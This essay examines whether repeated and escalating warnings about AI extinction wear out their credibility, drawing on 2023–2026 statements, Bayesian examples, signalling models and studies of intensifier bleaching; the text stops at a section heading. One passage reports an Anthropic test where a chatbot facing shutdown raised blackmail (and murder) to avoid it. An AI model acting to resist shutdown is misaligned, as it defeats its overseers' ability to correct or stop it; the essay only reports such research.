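# Does Escalating Urgency in Warnings About AI Erode Their Credibility?

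## What is the worry, and how have warnings about AI grown stronger?

Since 2023 a growing number of AI researchers, company heads and politicians have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Most of them mean superintelligence, AI with abilities well beyond those of people, and fear that its makers would be unable to control it. Some now attach dates to the warning, and in December 2026 a US senator called AI a national emergency. Other people, including many who share the fear, worry that an audience that hears a warning many times, or in ever stronger terms, or with a date that then passes without disaster, may be less ready to believe the next warning, even if it is right.

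### Urgency language and what it could wear out

Urgency language is wording that stresses how bad, how soon or how pressing a danger is. A speaker can stress any of these without the others. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stresses almost only how bad the danger is, in a single sentence that sets "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war and mentions no date. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, added a time frame. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes his post, which says that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Researchers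 call this emergency framing, which means presenting a problem as one that calls for exceptional action.

Such language might damage credibility, persuasive value or informational value, which are different things. Credibility is how far an audience takes a speaker to be both competent and sincere. If humanity is still here in 2031, a listener who remembers Coxon's phrase but has forgotten the "could" in it may decide that he was incompetent or insincere. Persuasive value is how far a message changes what people believe, support or do. Sanders's speech would have persuasive value if it made listeners more likely to back his bill. Informational value is how far hearing a warning *should* change a listener's estimate of the danger. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is when the danger is real than when it is not. If a speaker would issue the same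 warning either way, the ratio is one and the listener learns nothing from the warning.

These can move in different directions. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic where a chatbot facing shutdown raised the option of blackmailing its way out. The video flopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new title was not an invention, but the experiment was the same one as before. A viewer who took the stronger word for a sign of stronger evidence would have been wrong, so the change bought attention at some cost in information. (Whether it persuaded anyone is a separate matter, which a view count cannot settle.)

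Escalation, unlike repetition, means that the wording gets stronger over time. Warnings can also become more widespread without either, when new people say for the first time what others said years ago, or when an old message reaches a new audience. The clearest way to detect escalation is to compare one speaker's statements over time, but we can do that in only a few cases from the available record.

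### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It described an "out-of-control race" and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter did not use the word "extinction". It said when labs should stop but gave no date for the danger, and it ended cheerfully with the prospect of "a long AI summer". By early May it had 27,565 signatures.

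Ten weeks after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers explained in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct sentence would open up discussion. The statement raised the stakes of the warning from "loss of control" to "extinction". The Center's press office then went a little further than the signers. They had said that reducing the risk should be a priority "alongside" nuclear war, but the press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk.

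No word is stronger than "extinction", so anyone who wanted to sound more alarmed after May 2023 had to do it in other ways, such as predicting a nearer date, claiming more certainty or proposing a more drastic remedy.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, names a year in its title, though some of its authors expected the events later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published the same year by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives no date, but its title says without a "risk of" or a "could" that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI. That is far more certain than the 2023 statement. For Yudkowsky it was closer to repetition, since he had argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that everyone on Earth would die if development continued as it was. Soares signed the milder pause letter that month, but this does not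 show that his own view later hardened, because people may sign a joint letter that is milder than what they believe.

By the spring of 2026, much of the effort was going into reaching more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid an established creator to make with it got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute was planning to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety content. Some of these videos had lurid titles, but others were about how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave, and did not mention the most dire forecasts. Most viewers were probably hearing the warnings for the first time, so they would not have experienced them as repetition.

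The staff letter of July 2026 does not fit a pattern of steady escalation. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, among them the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote of "a real risk" that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. This was a weaker request than the pause letter's, made in calmer words by people with far more inside knowledge. However, CNN's wire story, which ran as ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the request sound stronger in its headline. Some signers also added personal comments that went well beyond the common text.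 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and of what people must do "to survive".

So the same letter could give readers a warning of at least three different strengths, depending on whether they saw the statement, the headline or the comments. Audiences judge the credibility of the warning they heard, which may not be the one the signers agreed on.

In September, Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that his argument was more careful than the phrase, since he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, not fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend),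 publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate of the probability at ">10% within the next decade". Such an estimate is called p(doom), a person's stated probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning but gave a horizon more than twice as long. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The phrases sound so alike that a casual reader would hardly notice the difference.

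Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The new element was that senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Not everyone sounded more urgent, though. Bengio wrote in *Time* that week that it was "not too late" to steer toward a safer path, and BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) set this line next to Coxon's.

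Sanders is the best example of how one speaker's warnings have changed, because his statements are on record and only months apart. In a speech on February 25, 2026, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), he already said that superintelligent AI could "pose an existential threat to the human race" and that experts had told him of "a real chance" that humans could lose control. He concluded that "we need to take a deep breath" and announced a bill for a moratorium on new data centers. In August, the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) reported that he had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". On September 3 he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)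 described him as the first prominent American politician to do so.

In the December speech, Sanders described the same stakes as in February, "a real possibility" that AI could threaten "the very existence of humanity". The emergency label and the demand for "immediate and bold action" were new, and he also said that he was "increasingly terrified". His warning had clearly escalated in its label, remedy and emotion, but not in its stakes. The label had no legal effect, as Gioino notes, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. In remarks that Giella reports, Sanders said that some people would call him an alarmist and that perhaps the experts' fears were misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

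A handful of prominent texts cannot represent everything people have said about AI, and they may be prominent partly because of their strong wording. Even among these texts, not every warning is stronger than the last. The stakes they describe reached their maximum in May 2023 and have stayed there. Some speakers have since become more forceful about dates, remedies and calling AI an emergency, while the largest group of insiders chose milder words.

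### The argument over crying wolf

As early as 2023, a few months after the pause letter, someone in the field argued on an online forum that the campaign to raise awareness might have succeeded too soon. The argument depended on timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The author thought that AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but noticed that lay colleagues were getting the impression from the news that it was close.

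On this account, if the longer timelines are right, people in 2028 will have seen the benefits of AI and many ordinary harms, but nothing near extinction, and the alarm of 2023 will look silly. Politicians who staked their reputations on it will feel burned, and researchers who had always talked about present-day harms will seem to have been right. This will happen just as the world enters the period of greatest danger, when it matters most that people listen to warnings. The author still favored warning people, but advised saying plainly that nobody knows the date, that it could well be more than a decade off, and that the work has to start now because it will take a long time and an early arrival cannot be ruled out.

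The main objection was that AI would keep advancing, and if it kept doing startling things, few people would look back on the warnings of 2023 as false alarms. The author called this a strong counter-argument. Others thought that impressive AI that mostly helps people could make the warners look even more foolish, because they would have tried to hold back something wonderful. So far, events support the main objection. In the comments to *Pacing the Frontier*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI lists "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics among the advances of the past four years, and the mood of late 2026 is nothing like the embarrassed calm imagined for 2028 in the 2023 argument.

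A later forum essay distinguished two forms of the accusation that AI warnings cry wolf. One is historical, and the investor Sarah Guo had made it at a conference when she remarked that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The essay reports finding no such fears. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers were frightened of overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, but these were fears of local harm. Some people did think the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but they were laymen, and physicists were united in dismissing the idea. AI differs from trains and electricity because the feared harm is extinction, and from the collider because many of the worried are experts.

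The Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a harder case. Programmers had warned of failures when two-digit dates rolled over, and little happened. The essay's answer was that little happened because programmers had spent years fixing the problem, and that they knew how to fix it, whereas nobody has an agreed plan for controlling superintelligence. This seems right as a defence of the Y2K warnings. It is less reassuring about credibility, since people still remember Y2K as a panic, and a warning that works can look false afterwards.

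The other accusation is that AI safety advocates have already made specific predictions of catastrophe that failed. The journalist Kevin Roose had said that people were starting to discount the warnings because new systems kept coming out and the world hadn't ended. The essay found that critics who made this charge cited no such predictions, and an open call for examples on Twitter produced none that were both specific and refuted. (Fewer than 10,000 people saw the call, many of them sympathetic, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist.) One supposed example was Hinton's 2023 forecast that smarter-than-human AI would come in 5 to 20 years, which can't be called wrong before 2043. Others were proposals to regulate models above a certain size, which were calls for precaution rather than predictions of disaster. The essay did concede that some of the proposed thresholds were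 far too low, covering models already in public use, and that they had done some damage to trust. It also said that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the safety community had cried wolf.

Both authors wanted people who warn about AI to stress their uncertainty more. One reader of the later essay objected that hedged language does not work in politics, and that an overconfident warner is likely to lose credibility only with technical experts, whose opinion matters less than that of voters and officials. That is an empirical claim about audiences, and much of the case for stressing uncertainty depends on whether it is true.

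The defence against the second accusation depended heavily on the early warnings having no dates. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement contains one, so the passing of time could not prove them wrong. This is less true of later warnings. An uneventful decade would not disprove Hubinger's ten percent estimate, which leaves up to a ninety percent chance of one. Coxon's "could" also means that he would not strictly be wrong if nothing happened, but he names the end of the decade, so people will be able to compare his warning with events in about four years.

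## How could a warning lose force by being repeated or strengthened?

An audience may stop heeding warnings out of boredom or irritation, but a perfectly rational listener could also come to discount them by assessing how strong the evidence they provide is. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the odds they gave the danger before the warning by the warning's likelihood ratio.

### Warning too often

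Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and knows that a speaker warns about 90% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. Out of 1,000 technologies, the speaker would warn about 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. So 45 of the 140 warnings would be correct, and hearing one should raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 32%.

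If the speaker becomes less selective and warns about 60% of safe technologies, the dangerous ones still bring 45 warnings, but the safe ones bring 570. A warning should then raise the listener's belief that a technology is dangerous only to about 7%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5. The warnings have lost force only because more of them concern safe technologies.

Stronger wording can also weaken a warning, even if the number of warnings stays the same. Suppose the listener starts out believing there is a 5% chance that a given technology is dangerous. The speaker says "risk of extinction" about 60% of dangerous technologies and 2% of safe ones, and "serious risk" about 30% of dangerous technologies and 8% of safe ones. Hearing "risk of extinction" should then raise the listener's belief to 61%, and hearing "serious risk" should raise it to about 16%. If the speaker starts using "risk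 of extinction" for every warning, the phrase should raise the listener's belief to only 32%, because the listener can no longer tell the grave cases from the doubtful ones.

If the speaker merely repeats the warning on the same evidence, the listener learns nothing new and should stay at 32%. A second speaker with an equally good record who had studied the question independently would raise the figure to 81%. Most real groups of warners fall somewhere in between. The 1,171 people who signed the staff letter of July 2026 work in the same industry and presumably read much of the same research, so their signatures count as more than one independent warning but far fewer than 1,171. Hearing a warning twice is no reason to believe it less. If people do respond less, the cause may be habituation, in which the response to a repeated signal weakens whether or not the signal was accurate.

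The arithmetic works only if the listener knows how often the speaker warns about safe things, and with AI nobody does. Listeners can check a weather forecaster's record against thousands of past days, but they have no list of technologies as powerful as superintelligence, some deadly and some harmless, against which to check warnings about AI. They have to guess, perhaps from what the speaker has said about other subjects or what the speaker stands to gain, and reasonable people may guess very differently.

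### Why speakers might drift toward overuse

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and matter only because of how listeners respond. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when listeners can learn from such statements, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If able people prefer the demanding job and less able people prefer the easy one, Sally has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If everyone wants the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. If she wants to seem only somewhat abler than she is, the employer can still learn roughly how able she is from what she says.

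People who warn of human extinction would die in it too, so they share their listeners' interest in survival, which is a reason to listen to them. But a speaker with that interest can still want listeners to be more alarmed than the evidence warrants, for instance because he thinks each of them cares too little about harm to everyone else. He may also need their attention for other purposes.

Farrer (2024), in *Political Communication as a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that political organisations compete for the limited attention of a wide audience, so each has an incentive to send "too many" and "too sensational" messages. An article in Lawfare compares this to overfishing a river. The comparison also applies to credibility if listeners can't tell the speakers apart. Suppose ten groups all warn at the original rates, with a likelihood ratio of 9. If one of them starts warning about 60%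 of safe technologies, the average false-alarm rate across the ten rises from 10% to 15%, and a warning from any of them should now raise belief to 24% instead of 32%. That group gets many more warnings heard and bears only a tenth of the loss. If all ten do the same, a warning from any of them should raise belief to only 7%.

Speakers may also warn too often because they fear blame for staying silent. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied banks that must report suspicious transactions and are fined for failing to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, the banks report too much, which can leave the government with less information. A researcher who would never forgive himself for keeping quiet about a real danger feels similar pressure, even without the threat of a fine.

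Making it costlier to send messages could help. *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009), which models junk mail and telemarketing, finds that this may raise the average benefit of a message, so that people examine more of them. Some AI warnings already cost the sender money. A researcher who resigns from a leading company to give a warning loses a salary, which makes the warning better evidence of sincerity, though not of competence, than a post from someone who loses nothing.

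*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes that lying harms the speaker, and that the harm rises steeply with the size of the lie. Almost all speakers in its model still exaggerate. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so they would take a speaker who told the plain truth to mean something milder. Even a speaker who would rather be accurate therefore has a reason to exaggerate. If audiences have come to read AI warnings this way, the calm wording of the July staff letter could have misled them into taking "a real risk" to mean a small one.

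Such inflation need not destroy information, because people can adjust to it. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues ran an experiment where a sender made a non-binding promise to give a receiver part of $10, and the receiver then decided whether to play. With a single sender, the average promise in the laboratory was a little under $5. When two senders competed to be chosen, it rose to between $5.60 and $5.90, but receivers did not expect significantly more money and senders did not give significantly more. More than half of the lone senders who promised $6 gave nothing, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who promised $6 under competition. People treated a promise of $6 under competition much as they treated a promise of $5 from a lone sender.

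This adjustment works as long as speakers can still make their message stronger. In Kartik's model there is a strongest possible message, and speakers with the most serious news all send it, while those with milder news can still be told apart. Warnings about AI have been at that limit since the extinction statement of 2023. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% and someone who thinks it nearly certain can both sign a statement about "the risk of extinction", so a listener can't infer from the phrase how likely a signatory thinks extinction is.

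Communication fared worse in other experiments than in the one with promises. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private information about their own preferences compete to influence a receiver. The senders exaggerated consistently, and more so over time, until communication broke down. One likely reason is that the receiver could not know how much to discount each message. In an earlier experiment, Minozzi and Woon (2013) gave some players instructions in political language and others instructions in abstract language. The political wording at first made players exaggerate more in line with their biases, but by the last round both groups were exaggerating persistently.

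AI warnings also compete with reassurances, and *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) suggests that exaggerations on the two sides do not cancel out. In its model, two opposed parties, such as energy companies and climate activists, can secretly take over news items. Both sides make heavy use of messages that would be very informative if they were honest. Citizens who know this discount those messages most, so they learn less than they would without the contest. This result depends on citizens being unable to tell which items are honest, and a signed statement by a known researcher is easier to judge than an anonymous clip on social media.

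All these models may overstate how suspicious listeners are. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. An exaggerated warning would stay persuasive for longer with trusting listeners, but their trust would also make exaggeration more tempting.

### When a date passes

A warning with a date lets listeners test the speaker. Suppose a speaker gives a 90% chance of catastrophe by a certain year. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is a good forecaster, meaning one whose stated probabilities are right. If the speaker is not, the listener relies on his own estimate of 5%. The year then passes without a catastrophe. The chance of this outcome was 10% if the speaker is a good forecaster and 95% by the listener's own estimate. The listener's trust should therefore fall from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or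 about 10%.

If the speaker had said 10%, the quiet year would have had a 90% chance on one view and 95% on the other, and trust would have fallen only to 49%. The table below also shows how far the speaker would move the listener's belief with the first warning, and how far if he then repeated the same figure for a new date.

| Speaker's figure | Listener's belief after the first warning | Trust after nothing happens | Listener's belief after the second warning |
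| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 47.5% | 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 34% | 21% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 49% | 7.4% |

The speaker who says 90% is easily the most persuasive the first time, but by the second warning he moves the listener less than the speaker who says 50%. The speaker who says 10% keeps almost all his credibility but never moved the listener much, from 5% to 7.5%. A low figure is not simply a better way to warn, because it protects the speaker's credibility partly by limiting how much he claims. Even then, after ten separate 10% warnings about unrelated dangers, none of which came true, trust should be down to 37%.

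Real listeners may not hear a probability. Someone told that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 might take this to mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If it doesn't happen, the speaker would lose little credibility under the first interpretation and much more under the second, and he doesn't control which one listeners choose. Listeners may also forget who said what. If they think of everyone who warns about AI as one voice, a failed 90% prediction would damage the credibility of people who had said 10%.

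A forecaster who cared only about his reputation might decide to say nothing. Smirnov and Starkov (2020), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, model a forecaster who chooses when to make a prediction. In their model, a prediction always hurts his reputation in the short run, and hurts it more if it comes late, while staying silent gradually improves it. Urging AI researchers to protect their credibility could therefore easily discourage warnings that are worth giving.

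### When a false alarm was the right decision

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it warned of, but issuing it can still be the right decision. The cost-loss rule, standard in weather forecasting, is to take precautions whenever the probability of the event is higher than the cost of precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If precaution costs 1 and the loss is 20, the threshold is 5%. At exactly 5%, acting on twenty warnings costs 20 and on average prevents one loss of 20, so the listener breaks even although 19 of the 20 warnings are false. At any higher probability, he comes out ahead. *When should the fire alarm go off*, an online essay about large future risks, makes the same comparison with a building's sprinklers, which dust should not set off all the time, though missing a fire is far worse.

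Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf when the probability of a wolf reaches 10%, although up to 90% of his cries might then be false. In the fable, the villagers gave up on him when about two thirds of his cries had been false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

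They mainly ask what a forecaster should do about such villagers. They suppose that the share of people who obey a warning depends on how high the forecaster sets the threshold. In the simplest version the two are equal, so if he warns only above 60%, 60% of people obey. They also assume that his forecasts are reliable and that every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. With a threshold *p*, a fully obedient public would avoid a share 1 − *p*² of expected losses. Since only a share *p* of people obey, this public avoids *p*(1 − *p*²). A 5% threshold would prevent only about 5% of losses, because hardly anyone would listen. When precautions are cheap, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38% of losses. This was close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. At either threshold, though, people get no warning of dangers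 that the forecaster puts at 50%.

Evan Hubinger estimates the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Whether that justifies a warning depends on the rule used. Under the plain cost-loss rule, it does if precautions cost less than a tenth of the loss, but under the 58% threshold it doesn't.

Roulston and Smith call the relationship between false alarms and obedience "poorly understood". They first treated all forecast probabilities as equally common, then tested a pattern in which high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. In the second case, raising the warning threshold reduced total costs by less than 5%. Extinction warnings probably resemble this case more than the simple one. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities and let the people who bear the costs decide when to act. The share of false alarms also depends on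 the pattern of forecasts. If all probabilities are equally common, a 5% threshold makes just under half of all warnings false, because most warnings come at probabilities well above 5%. The figure of 19 in 20 applies only to warnings given right at the 5% threshold.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people react better when given probabilities. In the experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a simple game. In each round, a student could pay for safety or risk losing 100 tokens, worth ten cents. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Some students saw the exact chance, some saw only advice to pay or to take the risk, some saw both, and some saw neither.

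When safety cost 75 tokens, most students without a forecast took the risk, so advice to pay went against their habit. In rounds where paying was the better choice, students who saw only the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw both the probability and the advice, and 62% for those who saw only the advice. Advice alone did slightly better than probabilities when it told students to do what they would have done anyway. Most warnings about AI are like the advice to pay, because they ask people to give up something they would otherwise go on doing.

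Students also became less willing to follow unusual forecasts after earlier ones had turned out wrong. This is the cry-wolf effect, a fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms. Students who saw probabilities showed it too, but Bolton and Katok estimated that the drop per false alarm was more than 50% larger for students who saw only the advice. If the students believed the instructions, neither drop was rational, because the probabilities were correct and the rounds were independent. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers make the same error when they find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities must be wrong.

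The experiment is a limited guide to warnings about AI. Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast as a false alarm, including reassuring forecasts that were followed by a loss, so they measured how people react to error in general. The students also played a hundred rounds for pennies and learned each outcome within moments. In a second study with 118 students, the researchers explained to some of them how the advice followed from the probabilities. This slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly improve their choices. Explanations may help more outside the laboratory. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that a single false alarm usually does not reduce later response if the public understands why it happened.

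### When nobody is left to confirm the warning

Someone who warns of human extinction can't regain trust by being right, as a hurricane forecaster can after some wrong forecasts, because no one would be alive to see that the warning was correct.

After the 90% warning, the listener from the example with dates should put the chance of catastrophe at 47.5%. If it happens, his trust in the speaker should rise to 95%, and if it does not, it should fall to 10%. Weighted by their chances, these average 50%, which is where he started, so he has no reason to expect in advance that his trust will fall. People would be around to see either outcome of a hurricane warning, but nobody would survive an extinction to trust the speaker more. Everyone who looks back on dated extinction warnings will therefore see only failures, even if some of the speakers were excellent forecasters and the catastrophe, by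 luck, did not happen.

If a speaker gives a 90% chance that everyone will die within a year, and the year passes quietly, listeners are right to trust him less, even though they could not have observed any other outcome. They could work out beforehand that a quiet year would be much more surprising if he was a good forecaster than if he was not, and it is hard to see why they should disregard this afterward. Survival is a weaker test of lower estimates. An uneventful decade has a 90% chance if the true risk was 10%, and a 99.9% chance if it was 0.1%, so living through one hardly helps anyone decide between two estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

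A rain forecaster's calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) becomes clear within months. Without such a check, a forecaster can give a number as freely as a strong word. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, model a platform that gives customers probabilities. They find that when the platform faces only a small penalty for a mismatch with the truth, its forecasts stray further from the truth and customers respond to them less.

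Listeners can still check intermediate predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year or whether they will resist shutdown in tests. If the speaker gave one of these an 80% chance, a sceptic gave it 40%, and it came true, a listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the speaker's view about a 67% chance. However, this only supports the part of the view that produced the prediction. Someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong that it will kill everyone, and a sceptic who also expected rapid progress loses no credibility when it happens.

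Many of the strongest warnings are also conditional. Years in which nobody builds superhuman AI do not count against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though readers may feel that they do. As with the Year 2000 bug, the absence of a disaster could mean that people heeded the warning. The calculations above leave out this possibility.

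## Do strong words weaken with use?

Using "risk of extinction" for every danger makes the phrase less informative without changing what its words mean. Over longer periods, a word can also lose its original meaning as its use widens, which linguists call semantic bleaching. Someone who calls a dinner "awfully nice" does not mean that it filled them with awe. Bleaching is common among intensifiers, words such as "very" or "insanely" that strengthen other words. If "existential" and "emergency" lose their meaning as "awfully" did, people who warn about AI will need new words to express it.

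### How "awfully" came to mean "very"

Luo, Jurafsky and Levin (2019), in *From insanely jealous to insanely delicious*, traced this process in English fiction from 1850 to 1999. They compared 250 adverbs used as intensifiers, such as "terribly", with 178 adverbs of similar frequency that mostly are not, such as "quickly". They represented each word in each decade by an embedding, a list of numbers that a computer derives from the words that usually appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity.

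If an adverb is bleaching, it should become less similar to its source word and that word's synonyms (for "awfully", words about awfulness) and more similar to "very", which has no other meaning left. It should also modify a wider range of adjectives, as "terribly" did. In 1850 "terribly" went with adjectives such as "deformed", "diseased" and "fatal", and by 1990 with "tired", "generous" and "good-looking".

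The intensifiers moved in the predicted direction on every measure, but so did the other adverbs on some of them:

| Measure | Intensifiers | Other adverbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the source word | Fell with one type of embedding, no significant trend with the other | No significant trend |
| Similarity to "very" | Rose | Rose more slowly with one type of embedding, no trend with the other |
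| Variety of meaning among the adjectives modified | Rose | Rose |
| Number of different adjectives modified | Rose | Rose more slowly |

The variety of adjectives did not distinguish the intensifiers from the other adverbs, probably because the collection of books grew over time and gave every adverb more chances to appear with new adjectives. The rise in similarity to "very" was also statistically weak among the intensifiers (p < 0.1), although it was significantly steeper than among the other adverbs. So the evidence for bleaching is good on average, but some words bleached little, if at all. In 1990 "terribly" and "awfully" were among the ten intensifiers most similar to "very", while "violently" and "severely" were among the ten least similar.

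Luo and colleagues also asked what starts the bleaching process. In "awfully behaved", the adverb describes how someone behaved. But dirt is itself awful, so a reader can take "awfully dirty" to mean "very dirty" without losing any meaning. "Insanely jealous" works the same way, since strong jealousy already seems a little mad. After meeting enough phrases like these, people begin to use the adverb where its old meaning makes no sense, as in "insanely delicious". The data fit this account, since adverbs that were closer in meaning to the adjectives they modified at the start of a decade bleached faster over the next ten years. This is a correlation and something else could explain it, but the similarity came before the bleaching.

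### Heavy use alone may not be enough

The linguist Dwight Bolinger, quoted by Luo and colleagues, thought that for speakers "all means of emphasis quickly become stale and need to be replaced", which seems to imply that repetition alone weakens a word. But *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) found that the most frequent words changed their meaning most slowly, across six historical collections of text in four languages. At any given frequency, words that already had several meanings changed faster. The study covered every kind of change in meaning, not just bleaching, but its results suggest that frequent use need not weaken "extinction". The word would be more likely to weaken if people began to use it for lesser things.

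Strong words can also change without fading. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to investigate intensifiers in 69 Project Gutenberg texts, about five million words. "Very", which comes from the Latin for "true", modified 807 different adjectives with no obvious preference among them. "Utterly" had become narrower, and about 80% of the adjectives it modified were negative or expressed a lack of something, such as "useless" and "impossible". "Deeply" still went mostly with words that suit the idea of depth, such as "rooted". The agent also reported that intensifiers replace one another over the centuries, with "very" taking over from "so", but the collection is too small to date this reliably and includes ancient works, which must be translations into much later English.

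"Crisis" is closer to the vocabulary of public warnings. The paper *embComp* (2019) presents a tool for comparing embeddings and applies it to over 50,000 English books from 1475 to 1700 and the English Wikipedia. "Crisis" was associated with illness and disease in the old books, and with finance and conflict in Wikipedia. The word moved to new subjects, but this does not show that it became weaker, because a financial crisis is not necessarily milder than a medical one. The comparison also skips about three centuries, so it can't show whether the change was gradual or how much of it is recent.

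### How strong do intensifiers sound?

Historical texts show how writers used a word but not how strong it sounded to readers. In *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, Bennett and Goodman (2015) asked 30 people online to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described as "expensive" with one of 40 intensifiers, from "very" to "surpassingly". They estimated that each extra syllable in the intensifier raised the guess by about 9%, and that a word ten times rarer raised it by about 13%. In a second experiment, which also used "old", "tall" and "beautiful", another 30 people ranked phrases by strength and again tended to rank those with longer and rarer intensifiers as stronger.

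Bennett and Goodman explain this with a model in which intensifiers have no literal meaning. A speaker chooses a phrase by weighing how informative it is against the effort of producing it. A listener who hears "phenomenally expensive" infers that the price must be unusually high, because otherwise the speaker would have used the easier phrase, "very expensive".

If this is right, a word should sound weaker as more people use it, because it becomes easier to produce and no longer signals anything unusual. But Bennett and Goodman compared different words at one moment and did not follow any word as it became common. They point out that the cause could also run the other way, since words for extreme things may be rare because extreme things are rare. Length and rarity explained 18% of the variation in the rankings but only 1.5% of the variation in the price guesses.

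Strengthening a warning may also achieve less than strengthening praise. *The Relative Power of Negativity* (Liebrecht, Hustinx and van Mulken, 2019) reports two experiments with written dialogues in which adding "really" or "very" to a negative judgment increased its perceived strength less than adding it to a positive one. Negative judgments already sounded stronger without these words. A warning about AI is negative whatever its wording, so "very dangerous" may not sound much worse than "dangerous". However, the experiments used everyday evaluations, and participants rated how strong these were, not whether they believed them.

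### Does strong language cost a speaker credibility?

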